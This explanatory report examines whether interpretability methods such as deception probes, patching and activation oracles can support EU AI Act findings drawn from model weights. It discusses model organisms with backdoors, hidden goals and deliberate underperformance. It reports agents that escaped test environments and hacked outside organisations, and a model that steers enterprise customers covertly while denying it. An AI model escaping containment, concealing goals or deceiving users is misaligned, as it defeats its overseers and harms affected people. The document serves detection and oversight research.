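# The limits of interpretability as a source of regulatory findings from AI model weights

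## Model weights and the methods for reading them

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that takes in text and predicts the text that comes next. Its architecture sets the order of the operations, and its weights are the numbers those operations use. Developers write the architecture, but an automatic procedure called training sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps to improve the model's outputs. Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal numbers represent and how they produce its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the causal steps. Researchers in universities and AI companies developed most of the methods to understand models better. A regulator, or an outside evaluator working for one, can apply the same methods to a model whose weights it holds, but it also needs them to support a statement of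 fact that the model's developer may dispute.

### What a weight file contains

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, has 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers, stored in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Nearly all of the weights (114.7 billion) are in blocks that transform the model's representation of each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Fewer than a billion are used for attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The model uses only about 5 billion weights to process any given token, because it routes each token through a few of its many parallel blocks.

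Safetensors is a common format for such files. The first eight bytes give the length of a header. According to the documentation on Docs.rs, the header is a short piece of structured text listing the name, number type, shape and position of every table of numbers. The rest of the file is the numbers. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, the file has no executable content, which makes it safe to open. Because it holds only the header and the numbers, someone who opens it can see that a table of 1,024 by 1,024 entries exists and read its roughly one million values, but can't learn from the file what they are for.

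A programmer writes each line of source code for a reason, and even compiled software has a readable original. A trained model has no such original. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The obvious parts of a network are also poor units of meaning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, describes how single neurons respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers to hold them, so concepts share numbers. Even when researchers work out what a network is doing, the answer can be strange. For example, researchers found that one small model trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) had learned a method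 based on Fourier transforms rather than the ordinary arithmetic a person would use.

Some researchers study the weights directly. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for single weights, but only in models whose training forces most weights to zero. It also confirms that individual weights in ordinary dense models do not match recognisable functions. An evaluator has to take the model as its developer trained it, so can use this approach only if the developer chose that kind of training. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) start from an ordinary model. They split each table of weights into a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input and removing any combination of the others, even one picked by an adversary, has little effect on the output. Their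 model had four layers and 67 million weights, making it roughly 1,700 times smaller than gpt-oss-120b. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) scale to a model of about 8 billion weights by tying each piece to the internal signals it reads or writes. Both ways of splitting the weights therefore involve running the model.

### Activations and access

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular input. Each layer produces a list of them for every token, often thousands long, and the next layer uses these lists as its input. The weight file does not contain activations, so someone has to run the model to get them, and they differ for every input. Nearly all interpretability research is on activations, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field pays little attention to how the weights compute them.

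An evaluator who holds a model's weights also needs the code for its architecture, the hardware to run it and, above all, a choice of inputs. The recorded activations show how the model processes those inputs. If a hidden behaviour appears only after a certain phrase, and none of the inputs contains that phrase, the activations may contain no trace of the behaviour.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual terms for the kinds of access an evaluator can have. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. White-box access means full access to weights, activations and gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each internal number changes), together with the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing some activations. The form closest to white-box access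 is called de facto white-box access, where evaluators can run any procedure they like on the model but cannot copy the weights. Every interpretability method described below works under that arrangement, so evaluators don't need their own copy of the weights to use these methods. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results, none of which are in a weight file.

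Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, so outside researchers can apply them only to models with public weights, as Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Much of the published evidence about how well the methods work therefore comes from small open models, and what evidence there is on the strongest proprietary systems comes largely from the companies that own them.

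### Five families of methods

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, such as true and false statements, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the activations. The classifier is usually a weighted sum with a threshold. Once trained, it can score any new activation, and its scores support the claim that the property can be read at that point in the model, for inputs like the training examples. A probe finds only properties that somebody thought to label. Sharkey and colleagues add that, because activations contain so many numbers, a probe can easily rely on an accidental regularity in the examples.

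Sparse autoencoders need no labels. Researchers record many activations and train a second network to represent each one as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, then rebuild the original from that combination. Ideally each entry, called a feature, stands for one concept. A person or another language model names each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Researchers can then claim that a feature which responds to a certain kind of text is active in a given case. The reconstructions lose some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model performed like one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The naming can also be unreliable. In an earlier language model, people interpreted the same direction in the activations quite differently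 depending on which collection of texts supplied the examples.

Circuit discovery looks for the subset of components that carries out a particular behaviour, and its main tool is activation patching. Run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and store the activations. Then run it on "The capital of France is", but replace one component's activation with the stored one. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information which distinguishes the two prompts. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the result as a difference. In simplified notation:

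effect of component k = F(run with k patched) − F(run without the patch)

Here F is some measure of the output, such as how much higher the model scores "Rome" than "Paris". Researchers repeat this across components to find the ones that matter, then form and test hypotheses about what each one does. Patching gives causal evidence, but only about what differs between the two prompts. In the example, it cannot detect the components that make the answer a city at all, since the answer to both prompts is a city. Lan and colleagues also warn that replacing F with another reasonable measure can change how the components rank, which is one reason different analyses can find different circuits.

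Steering tests how changing a model's activations affects its output. The researcher picks a direction, often the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, and adds it to or subtracts it from the activations as the model runs. The researcher then compares the resulting text with the model's output without steering. If the text changes in the expected way, the researcher can claim that the direction influences the behaviour, but only in a state that the researcher induced and that the model may never enter without steering.

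The newest family uses language models to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) copy activations from one model into reserved positions in a second model's prompt, next to a question such as whether the text the first model read was positive. The second model is a copy of the first that they trained on about a million examples with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train without known answers. One model describes an activation, another rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both when the rebuilt version is close to the original. For the models they tested, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

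The descriptions are easy to read, which is both convenient and dangerous. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, and the researchers trust broad themes that recur across several tokens more than any particular detail. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an activation oracle answers in a plain sentence with no sign of how certain the answer is. Such an answer is best treated as a lead to check by other means.

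### Reading a property and changing behaviour

On their own, probes, sparse autoencoders and written descriptions provide correlational evidence, which shows that an internal quantity is high when a property is present and low when it is absent. Patching and steering provide causal evidence, which shows that changing only that quantity changes the output as the claim predicts. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) draws this distinction and explains that it matters because a model can contain information it never uses.

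As a toy example, suppose a model's activation at some layer is just two numbers, and that they are (2, 1) when the model is about to answer a question. An evaluator has trained a probe for deception, with weights (0.8, 0.6) and a threshold of 1.5. The score is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, which is over the threshold, so the probe classifies the coming answer as deceptive. The evaluator then steers the model by subtracting the vector (0.8, 0.6) from the activation, which becomes (1.2, 0.4), and lets the model continue. The new score is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is under the threshold.

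Arithmetic alone guaranteed that drop. Whether the answer changes depends on what the later layers do with the two numbers, which the probe does not measure. If they compute the same sum as the probe and produce a false answer whenever it exceeds 1.5, steering turns a false answer into a true one, and the evaluator has causal evidence. But if they compute 0.6 times the first number minus 0.8 times the second, and produce a false answer whenever the result is above zero, the answer stays false because the result is 0.4 both before and after steering. The probe now classes that false answer as honest. It could still have scored well on its training examples if the two sums tended to rise and fall together across them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that many probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions,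 and accuracy does not show which of them, if any, the model uses.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a version of this test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, took an existing truth probe, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. They then ranked the features twice, once by how closely each lines up with the probe and once by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to small changes in it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The 27% is a best case. Across five repetitions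 with a smaller set, the averages were 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only ones. Shared features flipped more answers in every repetition, but on average the ratio was closer to two than to four. The removals also did not make the model honest, since in one set of 90 flipped answers, 86 went from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses, so a negative result does not show that the information is absent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in parts of the middle layers of image models that count objects, probes recover little about the count even though patching flips the model's answer.

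Correlational evidence can still be useful. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a method that flags a model both when it recognizes deception and when it deceives could still help catch the latter. This seems right if the method is used to prompt a closer look, but a claim about why a model behaved as it did needs evidence from an intervention.

### Why the field relies on model organisms

The toy example's later layers were written out, so a reading of its activations could be checked against them, but real models have no such reference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they generally lack ground truth for the information an activation encodes. Larger questions have this problem too. If nobody knows whether a commercial model has a hidden goal, nobody can tell whether a method that reports one is right.

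Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve a similar purpose, and some authors use it more broadly for any model that many groups study. *AuditBench* (2026) lists earlier examples with backdoors, which are behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, and others that deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. Karvonen and colleagues used twenty models that hint at a secret word but never state it. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability technique. The experimenters could calculate these percentages only because they knew the words. The oracle will also return an answer to the same question about a commercial model, but nothing will show whether that answer is correct.

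A model organism is a fair test only if it resembles the model it stands in for. *AuditBench* points out that it must not confess its flaw when asked, because finding a flaw the model readily admits proves nothing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that it should show the behaviour reliably, remain about as capable as the model it came from, and have activations that still look natural. For several well-known organisms, the developers reported little beyond how often the planted behaviour appeared. Natural activations matter because training on a narrow set of examples can leave marks that are unusually easy to read. To reduce this effect, the secret-word models' developers made 90% of the training data ordinary conversation.

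However well a model organism is built, its makers know which behaviour they put in but not the mechanism behind it. Researchers can know the mechanism if they compile a simple program directly into weights, but the resulting models are tiny. A flaw planted through brief extra training may also differ internally from one that arises unplanned over months. A detection rate on model organisms is therefore evidence about planted flaws, and applying it to a commercial model requires further argument.

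Obtaining the weights is a legal matter, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists them among the things the European Commission may request. Determining what an evaluator can conclude from them is harder. The conclusion may also have to withstand a challenge from a developer with more staff, more computing power and more experience with the model.

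## What a regulator's finding must withstand

A finding is a conclusion of fact that a regulator bases a decision on and must be able to defend. In the European Union, a developer can contest the Commission's finding twice, first in a written reply and later in court. The amount of evidence the Commission needs depends on the measure it wants to take, and its lightest measures require very little.

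### From a request for information to a fine

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Rules for their developers began to apply in August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Developers of models "with systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable ones, must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The office prefers to start with informal dialogues. If those fail, it can formally request information and documents.

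The AI Office may next evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do so to check whether a developer is complying, if the information the Office has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may then request access to the model. The request must set a deadline, mention the fines for refusal, and give its purpose and reasons, so the Commission has to decide what it wants to find out before it receives any weights.

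Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, lists access to the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The quoted phrase seems to cover recording activations, patching them and steering the model. Evaluators can be given as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also set minimum speeds for the system and require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

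Access must suit the objectives of the evaluation, so a developer could object to handing over weights if querying the model would settle the matter. Outside experts must also be independent. The Commission has to consider their contracts with this developer or any other over at least the previous twelve months, and the developer can object to an expert. Much of the experience with the largest models is inside the companies that build them, so the independence requirement may leave few candidates.

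Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in the draft that CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) describes. The reply can run to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. The developer gets the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts blacked out. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the developer can normally see the whole unredacted file, except the Commission's internal documents. The regulation does not specify whether recorded activations, trained probes or analysis code count as documents on the file. Without them, the developer's experts could criticise a result but would struggle to reproduce it.

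The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its *Article 101* page. It must first find that the developer, intentionally or negligently, broke the Act's rules, mishandled a request for information, refused access to the model, or failed to take measures that the Commission requested. All four grounds concern the developer's conduct, so a hidden goal in the weights would not justify a fine by itself. The Commission would have to connect it to a failure by the developer, such as neglecting to assess an obvious risk.

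Interim measures require much less evidence. The Commission can impose them before opening proceedings, based on a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that the evidence supports at first sight. It must also show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The measures are temporary, but they can include keeping a model off the market, which is one of the Commission's most drastic powers.

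If the Commission opens proceedings but finds no grounds for a fine, it closes them with a formal decision, which does not certify that the model is safe. It can reopen the proceedings later, for example if the decision relied on misleading information or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The best-known went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) at both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. According to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), the companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The Commission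 later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies, a spokesperson said, though formal proceedings could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No decision demanding access to another developer's model has become public. The power to demand weights is therefore untested, and these two cases may not test it, because they concern how the companies contained their agents and assessed the risks, which the companies' records can largely show. Some lawyers also argue that the incidents fall outside the Act, because it exempts research and both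 happened during testing.

### How EU courts review technical evidence

A developer that loses before the Commission can go to court. EU judges review a specialist regulator's evidence without repeating its work or choosing the answer they would have preferred. They apply a test from the merger case *Tetra Laval*, quoted in Herbert Smith Freehills' *General Court landmark ruling in Three/O2 Commission prohibition*. The evidence must be "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", include all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and be capable of supporting the regulator's conclusions. The Court of Justice of the European Union used the same test in 2023 in a dispute between the European Central Bank and the bank Crédit Lyonnais over a measure of bank capital. That case is a closer comparison than a merger because it also involved a technical regulator applying detailed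 rules to a company that understood its own business well.

Suppose the Commission relies on a probe that classified a model's answers as deceptive. Accuracy means that the probe really gave those scores, on those inputs, for the version of the model in question. Reliability means that a probe trained on a different sample of examples would give similar scores. For consistency, the scores have to fit the rest of the evidence, including what the model wrote. The requirement to include all relevant information is easy to overlook. If an evaluator tries 40 probes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

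1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

A file that contains only the one probe that fired would mislead the court, even if every number in it were correct. The last requirement is that the evidence can support the conclusion. A probe's score is only correlational, so it cannot show on its own why a model did something.

How far judges would defer to the Commission could depend on whether its assessment is "complex". Advocate General Emiliou, an adviser to the court, wrote in an opinion in the Crédit Lyonnais case that an assessment is complex when reasonable, well-informed people could disagree about the outcome, for instance because the regulator has to use models or assumptions to infer complicated facts from simple ones. It is not complex just because establishing the facts takes time and special knowledge. The opinion is quoted in a reader's comment on *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023), a post on the competition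 law blog Chillin'Competition. An advocate general's opinion does not bind the court, but if judges followed this one, they could examine closely whether a patching experiment changed the output by the stated amount, and leave the Commission more room on whether the result amounts to a systemic risk. The inference from "this direction is active" to "the model intends to deceive" would fall somewhere in between.

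In merger cases, the standard of proof is "more likely than not". *CK Telecoms*, a 2023 judgment, rejected a lower court's stricter test of "strong probability" and applied the same standard to approving and blocking mergers. A complicated theory of harm does not raise the standard, according to Clifford Chance's *Court of Justice overturns landmark GC judgment* (2023). It is unclear how much of this carries over to the AI Act. Judges may well want more than a bare balance of probabilities for a fine, because it punishes a company for what it did, while a merger decision rests on a prediction about a market. The court also has wider powers over fines, with unlimited jurisdiction under Article 101 of the Act to cancel, reduce or increase them.

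EU courts also look at how the regulator reached its conclusion. *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles*, an article on how these courts handle scientific uncertainty, describes a duty of care that requires officials to consider all relevant facts carefully and impartially. An evaluator who began with a suspicion would therefore do well to record the explanations they tested and rejected.

### Expert evidence in American courts

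In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses to have sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for checking this before they admit scientific testimony. It suggested that they consider whether the method can be and has been tested, its known or potential error rate, whether it has been peer reviewed, whether there are standards for carrying it out, and whether specialists in the field generally accept it. These factors are a guide, and a method does not have to satisfy all of them.

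Researchers can test interpretability methods on model organisms, and there is plenty of published work. The error rate is a bigger problem, because the known rates are for flaws that researchers planted. In *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, Afroze (2026) similarly argues that when police use a machine learning system, its high accuracy on curated examples does not establish that it works in real conditions of use. Afroze also warns that the validated version may differ from the one that produced the evidence. This is a serious concern for a probe, because further training can change the activations it reads.

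Judges have often been less demanding than the list of factors suggests. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), an appeals court allowed evidence from STRmix, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples, without requiring separate error rates for samples of different complexity. In *United States v. Miller*, decided the same year, the court did not apply this kind of scrutiny to a facial recognition match because it treated the match as a lead that a detective had then confirmed. Afroze objects that the detective had already seen the match and could hardly judge independently. An evaluator who uses an interpretability result as a lead faces the same objection unless the confirming test could have contradicted the result.

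Courts have also disagreed about how much a developer must disclose. Afroze describes two cases in which courts declined to make DNA software companies hand over source code, and a third, *State v. Pickett* (2021), in which a New Jersey court required disclosure under a protective order. In these cases a private company's method was evidence against a defendant, whereas in an AI Act case the company would be defending itself and would want to inspect the regulator's method.

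Rule 702 governs whether a court can hear an expert, but it does not generally bind an agency weighing evidence for its own decision. A US court reviewing that decision usually asks whether the agency acted arbitrarily or reasoned from the record. Review of a Commission decision is closer to this kind of review than to a *Daubert* inquiry, because the probe's scores are already on file and the dispute is about what they support. The *Daubert* factors would apply directly if, for example, a customer sued a developer in a US federal court and called the evaluator as an expert witness. In other settings, they are still a good list of the questions a hostile expert will ask.

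The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the United States no equivalent of Article 92. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December 2026, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. A voluntary commitment gives an auditor no legal power to demand weights, so what the auditor can examine will depend largely on its agreement with the company.

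### Three working tests

These rules suggest three tests for any conclusion an evaluator draws from weights, although only the list of access types in Regulation 2026/1755 was written with interpretability in mind.

Another competent analyst with the same model and question should be able to reproduce the conclusion. This requires more than rerunning the first analyst's code. The second analyst should be free, within reason, to choose their own examples, layer and output measure, because the developer's experts will attack those choices. Under the European Commission's regulation, a fine can come up to five years after the conduct, and each new investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The evaluator therefore needs to preserve the exact version of the model, the inputs and the random settings, or at least make sure that the developer does.

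A finding should also be defensible. The method should have a known error rate for this type of model, and the conclusion should hold up when experts paid by the developer challenge it. A result can be reproducible without being defensible, because analysts who all train a probe on the same flawed set of example lies will get the same wrong answer. Some researchers have proposed a numerical criterion that interpretability evidence should meet before anyone files it, but no EU rule contains one.

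Finally, a finding should be decision-relevant, meaning that a different result would have changed the measure the regulator takes. Take the agents that escaped from their test environments. If the Commission only wanted to know whether the companies' containment was adequate, it would ask for better containment whatever a probe found in the models' activations. Analysing the weights would add cost and give the developer's lawyers something else to challenge. But if the Commission were choosing between stricter containment and retraining the model, evidence about whether the model had recognised that it was attacking real organisations might affect the choice.

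Decision-relevance is the easiest of the three to check. An evaluator only has to write down what the regulator would do after each possible result, and can do this before asking for any access.

### Four kinds of finding

Suppose a whistleblower tells the AI Office that a popular coding model writes subtly insecure code whenever a project's files mention a particular company. An evaluator who gets the weights could try to establish four things, each generally harder to show than the one before.

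The simplest finding is that a property is present in the model's activations. An evaluator might train a probe on files that mention a particular company and files that don't, and find that the activations differ. This result is easy to reproduce but means little, since any capable model will register a name it has just read. A probe for "this code is insecure" would be more informative, although it might fire as often when the model reviews somebody else's insecure code as when it writes its own.

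A causal finding would be that the model's representation of the company makes it write insecure code. To show this, the evaluator has to intervene, which they could do by replacing the activations for the company's name with those for another company and counting the security flaws in the code that follows. If the flaws disappear, and swapping unrelated activations makes no difference, that is good evidence that the representation caused the flaws on those inputs. To explain a particular incident, the evaluator would also need the original input, which may exist only in a customer's or developer's records.

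The evaluator might instead want to show that one model is worse than another. Regulators often need comparisons, for example to check whether a fix worked or whether a model's risks have changed enough to reopen a case. The difficulty is that the same detector can have different error rates on different models. If a fraction p of a model's outputs are bad, and the detector catches a fraction s of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then

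share of outputs flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 5% of model A's outputs are bad, and the detector flags 90% of the bad outputs and 4% of the good ones. It then flags 8.3% of A's outputs in total (4.5% + 3.8%). Suppose 8% of model B's outputs are bad, and the detector flags 50% of the bad outputs and 1% of the good ones. It then flags 4.9% in total (4.0% + 0.9%). Model A looks considerably worse, although B produces more bad outputs. To compare the models properly, the evaluator needs to know, for each model, how often the detector misses bad outputs and how often it flags good ones. Counting actual flaws in the code would avoid much of this problem, so a comparison that ignores the weights is sometimes easier to defend.

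A finding that a behaviour is absent is the hardest to establish, because no finite set of tests covers every input the model might receive. This order of difficulty is only rough, since explaining one strange incident that nobody can recreate may be harder than comparing two models on a well-understood task.

### One suspicion, three decisions

The AI Office can respond to the coding model in several ways, and each needs a different amount of evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 models have attracted equally credible complaints and 100 of them have the hidden behaviour. An internal test correctly flags 60 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags 45 (5%) of the other 900. Of the 105 models flagged, 60 (57%) have the behaviour.

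That is more than enough to open an inquiry. The whistleblower's report alone, with a one in ten chance of being right, would justify asking the developer for information, since an innocent developer would lose only some staff time. A flag from the test could also justify an evaluation with broader access. The flag might contribute to a prima facie finding for interim measures if the harm were serious and urgent and there were also evidence that the developer had broken a rule.

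Ordering mitigation requires stronger evidence. Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to request mitigation when an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. A 57% chance alone looks weak for that, and 45 of the 105 developers would be changing an unaffected model. A second test with the same error rates would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first test's. It would flag 36 of the 60 affected models and only about 2 of the 45 others, so 94% of the models flagged by both tests would have the behaviour. However, two probes trained on the same activations are unlikely to be independent. A better test would be to run the model on matched projects that differ only in the company's name and see whether it produces the insecure code. If the flaws appear reliably, the regulator may not need the internal evidence to order a fix, though that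 evidence could help the developer decide what to change.

The "more likely than not" standard is of little use for clearing a model. The first test leaves 895 models unflagged, and 40 of them (4.5%) have the behaviour, so the evaluator could call any one of the 895 clean under that standard. But the evaluator could have said the same of each of the 1,000 models before running any test, because 90% of them were clean. The regulator should instead consider how much harm the 40 missed models could do. If it would accept a 1% risk that a cleared model has the behaviour, the test would have to catch about 91 of the 100 affected models instead of 60, with no increase in false alarms. The evaluator would also have to show that the test performs that well on commercial models, not only on model organisms.

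## Testing for a property named in advance

An evaluator's task is simplest when the regulator can name the property to look for, such as deception by a model or harmful intent in a user's request. The evaluator can then collect examples, train a probe on them and count the probe's mistakes. Google DeepMind already uses such probes in its Gemini products.

### From labelled examples to error rates

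Suppose the property is deception. The evaluator gathers perhaps 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 deceptive ones, runs the model on each, and records the activations at one layer. Call the list of activations for one answer h. Fitting the probe means choosing a list of numbers w, as long as h, and a single number b, so that

score = w·h + b

is high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. The product w·h is the same kind of weighted sum as in the earlier two-number example. The numbers in w belong to the probe, and the model's own weights do not change.

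The evaluator then sets a threshold, usually the score that only 1% of ordinary honest conversations exceed. Finally, they test the probe on a different kind of deception from the training examples, because nobody knows beforehand what form deception would take in the model under investigation. For example, a probe trained on lies about geography should be tested on a model concealing insider trading.

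The true positive rate is the share of deceptive answers that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Many papers instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If two deceptive answers score 3 and 1, and three honest ones score 2, 0 and −1, the deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

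A probe can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds a regulator would want. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents working under pressure, reports a probe for falsified statements with an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. With a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%. An evaluator should therefore ask for the true positive rate at a stated false positive rate and treat the AUROC as secondary.

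### Deception probes

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the best-known deception probe on a model they had instructed to be either honest or deceptive. The training examples were simple factual statements, each cut off a few words before the end. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they then tested the probe in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, such as one about insider trading. The probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms.

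In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt this probe at the UK AI Security Institute and could match the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method was to average the scores over each response, then choose a threshold that 1% of responses exceed. The code instead set the threshold using the top 1% of scores for individual tokens. With the threshold corrected, the true positive rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected probe is still a useful detector, but a developer's expert who found the error first could easily challenge the 96% figure in court.

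Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in November 2025, contains lies that models told because of a prompt or extra training. According to Cooney and colleagues' summary, probes like the one from February performed close to chance in many of its settings. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain these results. In one part, models give wrong answers to questions on dangerous subjects, supposedly to avoid helping with harm. An automated check disagreed with 34% of the labels that marked an answer as a lie.

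Cooney and colleagues then tested the February-style probe on prompt-induced lies across 31 open models. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.84, and it tended to do better on more capable models. They also trained 13 model organisms to have hidden behaviours, such as inventing academic citations, and to deny them. On these organisms, the same kind of probe scored 0.52, while a new probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?" scored 0.65.

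Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on these organisms, well above chance, meaning that they scored a lie above an honest answer about three times in four. But a threshold set on ordinary chat was wrong for the new data. An evaluator could adjust the threshold using labelled lies from the same model, though an evaluator who had those would already know that the model lies.

The strongest results come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. Their larger probes read six layers and many tokens at once, while older probes read a single layer. After each step of an agent's work, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's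 scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

The researchers tested the probes on three of the largest open models, working as agents with a hidden side task. The best AUROCs were 98.7% and 98.0% on two collections of scenarios, and results kept improving as training data was added, up to the full dataset. These are impressive results on realistic work. However, the agents had been instructed to pursue the side task, and the researchers set the thresholds for their true positive rates on the test data, which inflates those rates. On the longer tasks, they also had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to keep false alarms down, so an evaluator would need a fairly good guess about the misbehaviour before starting.

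Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on eight model organisms with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' work. The probe had to tell a false denial of a goal from a true one. Its median AUROC was 90.8%, compared with 75% for the earlier probes on a similar set, but individual results ranged from 63% to 99.7%. The organism with the 99.7% result steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. When the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. When it described the user as being on the free tier, where the model behaves normally, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials, so an evaluator who tested only free accounts would have found almost no sign of the hidden goal. The researchers suggest that the model's free-tier persona may not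 "believe" it has the goal.

### Harmful requests and the use of probes at Google

Harmful intent in a user's request is easier to study than deception, because a person can read the request and label it. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used harmful intent to compare plain linear probes with sparse autoencoders. They had expected the autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar data, since a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

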